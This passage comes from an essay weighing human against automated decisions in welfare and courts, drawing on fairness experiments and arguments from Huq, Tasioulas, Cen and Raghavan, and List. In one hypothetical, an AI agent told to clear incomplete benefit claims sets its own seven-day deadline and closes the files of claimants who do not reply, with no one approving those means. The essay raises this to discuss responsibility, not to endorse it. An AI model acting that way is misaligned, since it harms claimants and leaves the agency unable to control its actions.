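They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job if the manager decided. One participant preferred a person because a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". This is an understandable reason to want a human, but it is hard to generalize into an argument for human decisions. Applicants compete for the same jobs, so those who can charm a manager improve their chances at the expense of the others.

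In a second experiment, the researchers told 369 people that the human had preferences about characteristics such as race, gender, age or social class, while the AI would ignore them. If the preferences favoured the participant, 63 percent chose the human. If they worked against the participant, only 19 percent did, and if the participant didn't know whether they would help or hurt, 37 percent did. The comparison favoured the AI because the researchers stipulated that it was impartial, whereas a real applicant would have to rely on the employer's claim that it was.

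The third experiment made the bias less explicit. Participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Of those who imagined being respected, 19.3 percent wanted an AI to interview them, compared with 41.4 percent of those who imagined being looked down on. Expecting prejudice therefore roughly doubled the demand for AI, but most people who expected it still chose a human. Claudy and colleagues write that the preference for humans reverses when human bias comes to mind, which is true of the second experiment but not of the third.

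The order in which people are asked about humans and AI can change how they judge AI. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, from the University of Exeter, describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Half the respondents first considered whether human recruiters for public jobs would discriminate against them, and the other half first considered AI. Those who thought about human recruiters first had a better view of AI. Florian Stoeckel, a political scientist who worked on the study, warned that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could talk about human failings without showing that a particular system is fair.

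If an agency wants people to accept an automated decision for good reasons, the best-supported approach so far is to give specific explanations. Henning and Langenbach directly compared software and human decisions that both came with explanations, and the gap between them shrank. The loan experiment found that people view automated decisions more favorably when they can contest them, but it had no version in which a human decided alone, so it can't show whether this closes the gap. Reminding people of human bias can also narrow the gap, but it may do so by making the human look worse.

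### Whether any human will do

One explanation for these preferences is that people simply want the decision-maker to be human. McGuire and De Cremer (2023) tested this in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, using moral decisions in a company. Participants read about a leader that was an algorithm, a human or a human known to be humble. They considered the algorithm's decision less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than either human's, and humility made no significant difference. The researchers call this a "mere human effect" and conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human, not because of their moral values.

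Participants in the experiment preferred humans even when the humans had no special virtue, which is evidence against the idea that people only want a good explanation or a way to appeal. But humility is only one virtue, and not obviously the one that people look for in someone who makes moral decisions. Participants who read about an ordinary human leader probably assumed that the leader had a normal conscience, and they may have been responding to that assumption. If so, moral values do matter, and people assume that a human has them until they learn otherwise.

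The other experiments suggest that people can lose an initial preference for a human fairly quickly. Most people in the study by Claudy and colleagues no longer chose the human when they knew that person was prejudiced against them. Americans rated a police officer no higher than a program. A mere human effect may describe only people's initial preference, when they know nothing about the official. If so, it would not protect an agency whose officials already have a bad reputation.

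### Imagined cases and real ones

Almost everyone in these experiments on public decisions judged an imaginary case. This lets researchers change the signature on a fictional letter and be reasonably sure that the change caused any difference in ratings. They cannot easily refuse real people a school place at random to see how they react.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want the procedure if the decision affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers did not seem to differ, which counts against the suspicion that people want a human for themselves but accept software for everyone else. However, participants spent only about eight minutes on the scenarios, were paid $1.50, and had nothing at stake in the decisions.

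The researchers acknowledge that participants may behave differently in real life from how they answered. They cite earlier tests in which imaginary scenarios predicted real behaviour very well. But those tests concerned studies that encourage people to compare attributes, whereas each participant in this experiment saw only one of the four arrangements.

A real refusal might make the preference for a human either weaker or stronger. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, which suggests that it might be weaker. A claimant who urgently needs money may not care who refused her. But the preference might also be stronger, because a real claimant discovers over weeks of unanswered calls what a scenario describes in one sentence. Marie Noon spent months trying to correct an error in Michigan's benefits system, and nobody reading about Kim's loan had to do anything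 like that.

The humans in these scenarios are also better than many real ones. Participants accepted that an official would "always" do their own analysis because the researchers told them so. A real claimant would have to judge this from a signature, and an official with three minutes per case may sign without doing any.

People's opinions of a policy can also affect how they rate the decision-maker. In the rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues found that people who agreed more with the city's rules saw slightly more integrity in whoever enforced them, human or not. A host who opposes regulating holiday rentals may therefore rate the software badly because of the rule it enforces. The columnist David Colborne made a similar argument about unemployment benefits in Nevada.

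Some of the researchers study perceived fairness because earlier work links it to whether people comply with the law and cooperate with officials. But their experiments collected ratings and did not track whether anyone appealed, gave up or obeyed. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how the public would judge an agency's new system than of what claimants would do after it rejected their claims.

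## Whether people are owed a human decision

The experiments show how people react to human and automated decisions. They cannot show whether an agency wrongs a claimant by letting software refuse her claim, because people often like things they have no right to and ignore rights they have. An argument that people are owed a human decision therefore has to hold even if the public does not mind automated ones.

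According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population, including the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed a right to a human decision. The right takes three main forms. People may be able to contest an automated decision before a human reviewer or opt out and have a human decide instead, or the law may bar machines from making certain decisions.

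The law professor Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against a general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. He points out that people choose the data and the goal for every machine-learning system, so a right to some human involvement would rule out no system. The right must therefore mean, he argues, that someone judges the case after the software has classified the person affected.

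Huq then asks why that moment should matter. He does not treat "dignity" as a sufficient answer, because one survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses.

### Accuracy

The simplest argument is about mistakes:

1. The state owes people accurate decisions.
2. Humans decide more accurately than machines.
3. So the state owes people human decisions.

Huq weakens the first premise and rejects the second. American constitutional law requires a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, but it does not clearly give even a prisoner facing execution a right to a correct result. Huq also thinks machines will often make fewer errors than humans at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that the share of repeat offenders among those released could fall from 20 to 10 percent if a model's forecasts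 replaced judges' decisions. He acknowledges that critics doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals.

If the state owes people the more accurate decision, and a model forecasts more accurately than judges do, then it owes them a decision based on the model. A court that insisted on a judge working alone would violate their right. A right based on accuracy is therefore a right to whichever method is currently more accurate, not to a human decision as such.

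One model's success in court is weak evidence about a different model in a benefits office, so it doesn't show that a benefits agency should trust its own software. The agency may also never learn which of its refusals were wrong. Even with a more accurate forecast, someone still has to decide how high a risk justifies keeping a person in jail before trial.

A model's accuracy can also hide unfairness if most of its errors fall on one racial group. Huq takes this seriously but considers it a problem of equality that returning to human decisions would not solve. Officials' errors can follow the same pattern, and there may be more of them.

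### Taking part

A second argument is that people have an interest in taking part in important decisions about themselves, even when this will not change the result. On this view, only a human decision-maker lets them take part, so the state owes them one.

Huq answers that the law gives this interest little protection even where the stakes are highest. Most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer. Those who represent themselves must follow formal rules they probably do not understand, and may find the court as baffling as any algorithm. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is a habit our children will not share, and says it may be little more than an "aesthetic preference".

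This is one of his weaker replies. Existing law is only a rough guide to what people are owed, as he says. He also admits he may have no complete answer to someone who thinks a state is legitimate only if people can take part personally. As for the children, Pew found that adults under 30 were the age group most uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI.

### Giving information

People also want to take part because they have information that the software lacks. Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. The argument is that people subject to a decision often have facts that would correct the result, and that the agency owes them human review because only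 a human can take those facts in.

Huq objects that human reviewers introduce errors as well as remove them. Until 2005, federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion, differences between their sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Studies have also found that when probation officers override risk scores, predictions become less accurate overall.

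Huq doubts that review would help even if an agency limited it to people who were refused by a small margin. People with bad claims will appeal too, and wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim. Each time a reviewer wrongly reverses a refusal, money goes to someone who does not qualify when it could have gone to someone in need. If the law lists the facts that count, anything else a claimant wants to say is irrelevant. He concludes that the agency owes Taylor a better system.

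The evidence about overrides applies only loosely to Taylor's case. A probation officer who overrides a risk score replaces one forecast with another. Noticing that a record is wrong is much easier, and an official can usually tell good appeals from bad ones by asking for a document. So Huq has not shown that this kind of review makes decisions worse.

But the argument has a different weakness in its premise that only a human can take in the correction. A program can accept a payslip and recalculate. The loan experiment in which Kim could appeal supports this objection, since participants valued a chance to object but showed no reliable preference between the two kinds of appeal. The argument therefore supports only a right to put evidence before the decision-maker, human or not. People will still need an official when the program has no way to record what went wrong.

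### Reasons and individual treatment

Another argument is that a human must decide whether the state coerces people or refuses them benefits, because the state may do either only for reasons it can give, and software has no reasons.

Huq points out that the state often acts without having to give reasons, as when police stop people in the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, or legislatures change people's lives by statute. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied earlier when they chose the model's goal and the data.

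Neither point seems enough to defeat the argument. The state often fails to give reasons, but it does not follow that it may refuse a benefit without any. The designers' reasons explain why the agency uses this model, but not why this claimant is ineligible. Still, a program that applies a written rule can display the rule and the fact that decided the case, so the argument applies only to some software.

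A related argument is that the state should judge people on their own conduct and circumstances, while a statistical model judges them by their resemblance to others. Huq replies that human officials generalise too, and that a model may use more facts about a person than an official would. Governments also rely on population statistics when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and few people think this fails to treat them as individuals.

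He allows one qualification, adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, infers that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and it looks blue to her. If the screen was another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's belief depended on the screen's actual colour. A state that punishes people on the owner's kind of evidence will not deter anyone, because the evidence against them would be the same whatever they did.

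Huq sets this aside because deterrence is the state's concern and most government models predict the future. But whether a claimant earned $5,000 last year is a question about the past, and she has her own reason, apart from deterrence, to want the answer to depend on what she earned.

### Effects on society

Some people defend human decisions for their wider effects. They argue that software makes decisions cheaper, so the state makes more of them, and that requiring a human to decide would slow the state down. Staff may stop checking what the software produces. Automation gives more power to agencies and companies that hold a lot of data, and the law may stop developing if nobody has to think about new cases.

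Huq shares several of these worries, but he thinks a right that individuals invoke case by case is a poor remedy. It depends on who happens to complain, and people who rely on an agency are badly placed to resist it. He cites fifty years of American experience with criminal procedure, in which the state has tended to find ways around defendants' rights. He prefers auditing the systems and breaking up the concentrations of power.

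Robodebt supports both sides of this dispute. Requiring a human to decide would have slowed the scheme and so limited the damage. But the government could also have limited the damage by asking employers for fortnightly pay figures before raising any debt, which would have protected people who never thought of complaining.

### A right to a better machine

Huq proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the usual industry performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in the statistical sense, which means, for example, that 64 percent of the people who score 0.64 turn out to qualify. Huq leaves most of the detail to later work.

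The right would protect people against bad systems, but if a good system makes a mistake about someone, Huq does not think the mistake by itself wrongs her, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. That may be true of the original decision, but it is harder to accept once she has shown the agency the mistake and the agency has not corrected it.

Huq also accepts limits on automation. He thinks governments should not use machine learning where they lack good data or where nothing measurable corresponds to what they want to know. Some critics say software that evaluates teachers has this second problem. He also rules out machine learning for decisions that involve ethical judgement, which would exclude many court decisions because he thinks they have a moral element. In practice, this last limit resembles the form of the right that keeps machines out of certain decisions, but Huq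 bases it on what the technology can do rather than on anything the individual is owed.

That kind of limit may not last. Huq was writing about predictive models and expected moral judgement to stay beyond machines for the foreseeable future. Language models now draft decisions with reasons, as one does in Nevada's benefit appeals. An objection based only on machines' poor moral judgement will no longer apply once they judge well.

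In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese expects that calls for a right to a human decision may eventually be replaced, at least in some cases, by calls for a right to a machine decision. He argues that many people would rather use an automated process than deal with a perfunctory official or wait several years. His example is eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute.

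The eBay example is weak evidence about government. People who have disputes may be the ones who trade most, and an unhappy customer can shop elsewhere. But Coglianese's conclusion follows from Huq's approach. If the state owes people the best available decision, it wrongs them by insisting on a human who does worse. Anyone who wants to reject that conclusion needs a reason to value human decisions apart from their quality.

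### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer such a reason. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves, through the same process and with the same effects.
2. A machine is not vulnerable to the process or effects of its own decisions.
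3. So a machine should not judge people, however well it does so.

A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that the neighbour could one day sit on a jury that convicts her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this knowledge changes the act of judging, and makes a verdict something citizens do to themselves as a group. They say the legal system won't be ready for robot jurors until robots can also be defendants.

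Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal matters only because it serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the point is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear, it might be enough for the legislators who set those burdens to live under the same law. The best reply is that self-rule is itself the end. If citizens should govern one another, a system that produces the same verdicts without them does not achieve self-rule.

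The first premise also seems too strong. A citizen who decides asylum claims will probably never have to seek asylum in her own country, and an adult judge in a juvenile court will never stand trial as a child. Few people think this disqualifies them. If one replies that the first might have been born elsewhere and the second was once a child, the argument depends more on the decision-maker's ability to imagine the other person's position than on any real risk of being in it.

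Huq's points about accuracy do not affect this argument, because it is meant to hold even if machines decide better. His remarks on mercy are more relevant. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. But a prisoner with no right to parole can still have a right to a hearing before a board that can grant it.

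The claim that mercy cannot be automated is more doubtful. Tasioulas (2024) points out in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that sentencing guidelines can make an offender's repentance a ground for leniency. Software could apply such a guideline, although someone would still have to decide whether the offender was sincere.

### A judge who stands behind the decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appeal judges. His main opponent is the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas acknowledges that human judges are inconsistent. He cites a study of randomly assigned American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent.

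In his view, the rule of law exists mainly to respect rational autonomy, the ability to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and decide. He argues that a decision-maker who lacks this ability cannot fully respect it in others. Current AI lacks it, so people lose something when AI replaces a judge, even if the AI reaches the same verdicts.

Part of what they lose is an explanation of the right kind. An explanation must exist, ordinary people must be able to follow it, and it must justify the decision rather than merely describe how the system reached it. Tasioulas gives the example of a model that told wolves from huskies in photographs by checking for snow. The justification must also be what actually produced the decision. Volokh drops this last condition and asks only that an AI judge offer reasons that support the result. Tasioulas compares such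 reasons to fool's gold.

Huq would object that human minds are opaque too, and a judge's written reasons may not be her real ones. Tasioulas can answer that a judge is at least capable of reaching a decision because the law requires it, while a model that detects patterns is not. This answer does not apply to every program, since Tasioulas allows that older, rule-based software might meet the demand for explanation.

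Tasioulas's second point also applies to rule-based software. A judge commits herself to following the law and to her ruling in the particular case, and the losing side can hold her to both. Tasioulas thinks this answerability is valuable in itself. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The people who build and deploy a system also answer for it, but Tasioulas considers this a different kind of responsibility, owed in a general way to everyone the system affects. A judge answers to the person in front of her for the decision in that person's case.

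He also values reciprocity between the judge and the parties, who are all trying to work out what the same law requires of them. In a trial, each side argues its case and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered the arguments.

The loser of a case can think the ruling wrong and still value having had a judge who took responsibility for it. This seems to be more than an aesthetic preference, which is what Huq calls the wish for a human. But Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy people should give up for this value. Few patients would accept a much less reliable diagnosis just so that a physician could take responsibility for it. In a profile of Tasioulas, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* presents the right to a human decision as an example of a new human right. His chapter supports a more modest conclusion, that replacing a judge loses something of value, which better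 verdicts may or may not outweigh.

### The right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the fact that every statistical rule fails for some people, usually without anyone knowing which ones. A rule can fail because the data include few people like the person being judged, because conditions have changed, or because the model is too simple or lacks a relevant fact. Accuracy is an average, so high accuracy does not show that the rule suits a particular person. If many employers use the same hiring software, they may all reject the same applicant, whereas human recruiters make different mistakes from one another.

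From this they conclude that institutions should not presume that a rule fits the person in front of them. Before it harms someone, an institution must take enough care to rule out that she is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more confident it has to be. Three things matter:

- **Individualisation** means how much relevant information about the person the rule uses.
- **Uncertainty** has two parts. More information can remove some of it, as knowing today's temperature improves a forecast for tomorrow. The rest remains whatever anyone knows now, because the outcome is not yet settled.
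- **Harm** means what the person stands to lose. No amount of data about a newborn baby could justify confining it for life because a model predicts that it will commit murder.

Cen and Raghavan argue that the right to be an exception doesn't depend on whether a decision is correct, in response to the objection that everyone who dislikes a result will claim to be one. An institution that respects the right can still make mistakes. A court that sentenced people by flipping a coin would violate the right, and would wrong even those who received the correct sentence.

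Huq agrees that a mistake alone does not prove a wrong, but he judges a system by its overall mix of errors, while Cen and Raghavan want it to be suitable for each person it harms. He could object that an agency that pays everyone it is unsure about will pay people who do not qualify, and one that investigates them all will have less time for other work. Cen and Raghavan partly allow for this, because an institution could defend itself by showing that a better procedure would need significant resources or disproportionately harm others.

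They say explicitly that the decision-maker may be a machine if it properly accounts for its own uncertainty, so the right they describe is not a right to a human decision. An agency could satisfy it with software that refuses a claim only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise requests more evidence.

### Judgement among equals

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) bases its argument on the work of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. Arendt thought that in politics people meet as distinct individuals, can begin something new, and judge well by considering how a matter looks to others. The article uses "Arendtian practices" to mean occasions when people come together as equals, exchange arguments and reach a joint decision. It argues that democracies need citizens who have had this experience. Because automation takes over decisions that could have given people that experience,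 the article concludes that people should keep some decisions for themselves, even if the software is unbiased.

One could object that a benefits office does not provide this experience anyway, because the official and the claimant are not equals and a $5,000 threshold leaves them nothing to discuss. Arendt herself saw the rule of bureaucracy as a danger. The best reply is that shared judgement can happen elsewhere. The article's examples are judgement among colleagues, in neighbourhood associations, and in patient groups that push for changes to the health system. In the benefits case, people could judge together when they choose the threshold or the model's cut-off, which gives claimants a reason to want a say in that choice.

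Huq's reply about effects on society applies here. If citizens lose the habit of deciding things together, everyone is worse off, and giving one claimant a human reviewer will not restore that habit. Juries are probably the best case for the Arendtian argument, because ordinary citizens on a jury reach a judgement together about a particular person.

### The hurried official

Huq's observation that a human can be worse for a person's dignity than a machine challenges all of these arguments. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may hear about someone's failings, judge her quickly and perhaps come to dislike her, sometimes in public. A machine does not judge her in this way. Huq suggests that an automated process might spare welfare recipients some of the stigma of applying. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a therapy chatbot whose users said they did not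 feel judged, and dating apps that let people avoid matchmaking by family and friends. The experiments by Claudy and colleagues give him some support, since expecting prejudice made people more willing to be judged by an AI.

This official is a problem for the argument from role reversal. She meets its condition because she could lose her own job and have to claim benefits, but she may still be contemptuous.

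Tasioulas has a better answer, in a passage he quotes from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Those who treat slaves rush between patients and prescribe without listening or explaining, while those who treat free people discuss the illness and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. Both kinds are human, and the doctor who treats slaves behaves much like Huq's official. So Tasioulas's argument supports a decision-maker who listens and gives reasons, and an agency does not provide one merely by assigning a person to the case. If an official has three minutes per file, most of what Tasioulas values is already missing before the agency introduces any software.

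### The claimant who scored 0.64

In version (c) of the benefit claim, the model estimates a 64 percent chance that the claim is valid, below the agency's cut-off, so the agency refuses it. The refusal is correct because the claimant really is $200 short. Has the agency still wronged her?

By Cen and Raghavan's standard it has. The agency refused her although its own model rated her claim more likely valid than not, and it could have settled the question by looking up her earnings. Tasioulas would add that the refusal agreed with the law only by coincidence, since a woman who earned $6,000 and had the same score would have received the same letter. The agency, like the laptop's owner, guessed at something it could have checked.

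Huq can reach much the same conclusion without mentioning humans. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated statistically, the agency will refuse many valid claims. Comparing earnings with the threshold would avoid those errors, so a right to a good machine decision would presumably require the program in version (b). That program would also satisfy Cen and Raghavan, and could give the claimant the true reason for her refusal.

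The program could not be in the claimant's position or personally stand behind the refusal. The official in version (a) could do both, but she has no discretion and cannot show mercy. The loss seems small for a claimant who is $200 short, and an agency could reasonably accept it if the program were faster and more reliable.

The balance changes if the law requires a judgement. Suppose people who resigned can claim benefits only if they had good cause, and a claimant left because her manager shouted at her every day. No record contains the answer, and somebody has to decide how much a person should put up with at work. Under Huq's own limit on moral judgements, a human would decide this for now. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would leave it to a human permanently, because they argue that the decision-maker should be someone who might face such a manager herself.

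## Whether the objection mistakes software for an agent

The claimant who is $200 short loses little when a program replaces the official, so it is worth asking what she means if she is still angry that "a machine" refused her. She may be wrong about who refused her. That is the second reading of the public's objection, and it rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The objector complains that a machine made the decision.
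2. Making a decision takes a kind of agency that software lacks.
3. The software carries out choices that people made when they designed, bought and configured it.
4. So those people made the decision, and the complaint is aimed at the wrong object.

If the argument is right, the mistake does practical harm. Legislators can lower an earnings threshold and managers can cancel a contract, but complaining to a program achieves nothing. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries that some public figures now imply that the technology is responsible for what it produces. He argues that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily the companies behind them can dodge responsibility. Institutions sometimes encourage the confusion to distance themselves from a morally suspect decision, a practice philosophers call agency laundering.

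### What software is supposed to lack

The ethicist Deborah Johnson defends the second premise in detail in *Computer systems* (2006). She takes five conditions for action from philosophy. An agent must have mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". The agent must also behave outwardly, the mental states must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm. A benefits program arguably meets the last four. Its internal workings cause it to issue a letter, which leaves a claimant without money. Johnson thinks that it fails the first, because computers have no mental states and in particular no intending to act.

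Johnson explains intention with an example. John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John picks it up and shoots. John formed an intention to act and Jack did not, a difference she traces to their freedom.

Some of Johnson's opponents reply that learning systems are also unpredictable and so might be free in the way humans are. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether the unpredictability of computers resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally. She concedes that this respect is mysterious even in humans. That answer supports suspending judgement, but she draws the much stronger conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents.

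Her conditions also concern moral agency, but "decide" has a weaker everyday sense. A dog decides which way to run around a tree, though nobody holds it morally responsible. The second premise is plausible if deciding means acting on reasons one could be blamed for, but doubtful if it only means selecting one option over another.

Johnson supports the third premise with the example of a landmine that kills a child who steps on it years after a war. Neither the mine's designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She thinks the same is true of software, where the designer, the artefact and the user act together.

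But Johnson does not fully accept this conclusion. She calls computers moral entities, though not moral agents, and wants people to evaluate all three parties, including the artefact. It makes sense to condemn landmines for being unable to tell a child from a soldier. Similarly, a claimant can criticise a program that has the threshold coded as $5,500 without thinking it meant to harm her.

### The same rule, applied by an official and by a program

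In versions (a) and (b) of the benefit claim, the same legislators set the $5,000 threshold and the same managers run the agency. If the claimant thinks the threshold is too high, the misattribution argument is plainly right that she should complain to the legislators, whether a person or software compared her earnings with it.

She may also believe that a human official would have paid her. This is a separate mistake. She has overestimated the official's discretion, which she could do without having any view about whether the program is an agent.

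However, the argument has an awkward consequence for version (a), because the official did not choose the threshold either. If carrying out other people's choices is not deciding, then the official decided nothing, and a claimant who blames her makes the same mistake as one who blames the program.

Johnson's account avoids this result because it holds that the official acts. The official could question the rule with her supervisor or refuse to send the letter, and another official with the same instructions might do so. Version (a) therefore includes someone who acted towards this claimant in particular, and version (b) does not. The argument shows that the program is no substitute for that person, but it gives the claimant no reason to be indifferent to the person's absence.

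### The complaint that nobody considered the case

Someone who says "a machine decided my claim" may mean that no person looked at it. Suppose a hospital patient rings for help all night and reaches only a recorded message. She complains that no one answered, because a recording is not a person, and she does not think the recording neglected her.

A claimant who complains in this way accepts the second premise. She objects to the program because it cannot consider anything. Nevada lawmakers heard from people who had lost their benefits and could not reach an actual person, and those people were probably making this kind of complaint.

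If most objectors are complaining that nobody looked at the file, the first premise misdescribes them. They would still agree with its defenders that the complaint should go to the managers, who arranged this. But they would disagree about what the complaint is, because they object to the managers' choice to leave people out as well as to the threshold.

The reply is weaker in version (b) than elsewhere, because an official who considered the claim would have compared two numbers and refused it. The reply also leaves open how many people do see the software as the culprit, which only evidence can settle.

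### Actions that no person specified

The third premise fits a rule-based program best. In version (c), nobody wrote a rule that gives this claimant a score of 0.64. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people still design such a system, even though part of the design is automated. They choose the learning method and the data, and they decide how to test the model and when it is good enough to release. In version (c), someone at the agency also chose the cut-off, and the score affects no one until the agency applies it.

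AI agents, which plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal, are a harder case. Suppose an agency tells one to clear 10,000 incomplete claims. The agent emails the claimants for their missing payslips, gives them seven days, and closes the claims of those who do not reply. Nobody at the agency chose the seven-day deadline, or considered whether closing a claim was an acceptable way of clearing it.

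The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), would probably count this system as an agent. He requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and a capacity to act on those goals in light of the representations. For example, a person believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. List calls anything that meets these conditions an intentional agent, but a moral agent must meet further conditions.

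Johnson considered a similar case in 2006, a program that learns the best way to plant malicious code in other people's computers. She replied that it learns as its designers programmed it to learn. If they and its users cannot foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's interests. List compares the makers of an autonomous system to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what the children do as adults. This comparison understates the makers' responsibility, because an agency can retrain its software or switch it off, and parents have no such control over an adult child.

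So a claimant whose file the AI agent closed can truthfully say that software decided, in List's sense. The second premise fails for such systems, unless deciding requires moral agency. Her complaint still belongs with the agency, because it set the goal and let the system choose the means. Bryson's argument does not depend on the second premise, since she accepts that learned systems can select actions. She holds people responsible because they made and released those systems.

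### Institutions as artificial agents

The misattribution argument also assumes that people make the decisions when software does not. Often an institution makes them, and institutions are artificial too.

Building on a book he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit, List argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations similarly treat states as having goals. List thinks that if the best explanation of a group's behaviour has to ascribe goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has them. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not an agent in this sense, because ascribing a shared goal to them explains nothing.

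A group can also reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the law pays people who resigned if their workplace was unsafe, their employer withheld wages or their manager abused them. Three officials hear a claim and vote on each ground separately:

| | Unsafe workplace | Withheld wages | Abusive manager | Should the state pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
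| Official 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Official 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Panel, by majority on each ground | No | No | No | No |

A panel can refuse a claimant money even when every official on it thinks she should get it. Only humans were involved, but none of them decided that she should be refused. List cites formal results showing that this possibility is hard to avoid when groups try to be consistent.

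In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman describes states and corporations as robots that humans started building a few hundred years ago, with powers no individual has and no need ever to die. The New Statesman review concludes that handing judgement to machines is much less new than people think, because they handed much of it to the state long ago. On this view, human and automated decisions differ only in degree.

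That conclusion undermines a simple contrast between human and machine decisions, but it does not justify the complaint that a machine decided. The rule and the claimant's earnings are enough to explain the refusal in version (b), so there is no need to ascribe goals to the program. The benefits agency is a much better candidate for an agent. If the agency decided in both (a) and (b), a claimant who blames the program has misidentified the decision-maker, even though the agency is artificial too.

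The difference of degree may also be large. Runciman himself calls corporations and states "both like and unlike AIs" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). List points out that a group cannot act unless some of its members do, while an AI system can run with little or no human input. A group's members can notice that a month's wages are missing, or tell a journalist what the agency is doing, although Robodebt shows that they may do neither.

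### How much mind people see in software

Psychologists have measured how much of a mind people attribute to machines, which helps show whether the public mistakes software for an agent. They usually distinguish the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions from the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In most of them, one group read about a human facing a grave decision and another read about a computer facing the same one. Participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate how acceptable it was for the human or computer to decide and, in many of the studies, how much the decision-maker could think and feel.

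One study concerned parole. In another, a car had hit a child called Jason, who would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. The doctor or computer chose to operate and Jason recovered. A third concerned a missile strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children. The average ratings were:

| Decision | Acceptable to decide: human / machine | Can think: human / machine | Can feel: human / machine |
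|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 / 1.80 | 3.88 / 2.73 | 3.70 / 1.20 |
| Operation that succeeds | 3.43 / 2.71 | 4.36 / 2.51 | 4.03 / 1.26 |
| Missile strike that fails | 2.77 / 1.65 | 3.53 / 2.39 | 3.05 / 1.08 |

These participants did not mistake the computer for a person. They rated its ability to feel close to the lowest possible score, although nobody in these three studies told them that it had no feelings. Differences in perceived mind statistically accounted for much or all of the gap in acceptability. For the successful operation, perceived ability to think accounted for the gap, and perceived ability to feel did not clearly contribute. People seem to have agreed with Johnson that the computer lacked a mind, and to have concluded for that reason that nobody should let it decide.

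The study's design limits what it can show about misattribution. Participants read that the computer was "charged with making the decision", so they had no chance to say that the hospital had really made it. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave a wrong answer when asked who had decided. Most of those people were probably careless, but a participant who answered "the hospital" would presumably have been excluded too.

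The parole comparison was uneven as well, because the human committee included legal and mental health experts, while the computer was a machine for calculations and estimates. The stakes were also extreme, and a benefit refusal is likely to provoke a milder reaction than a missile strike. The gap in acceptability was 1.6 standard deviations for parole and 0.6 for the successful operation, compared with an average of about 0.2 in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues.

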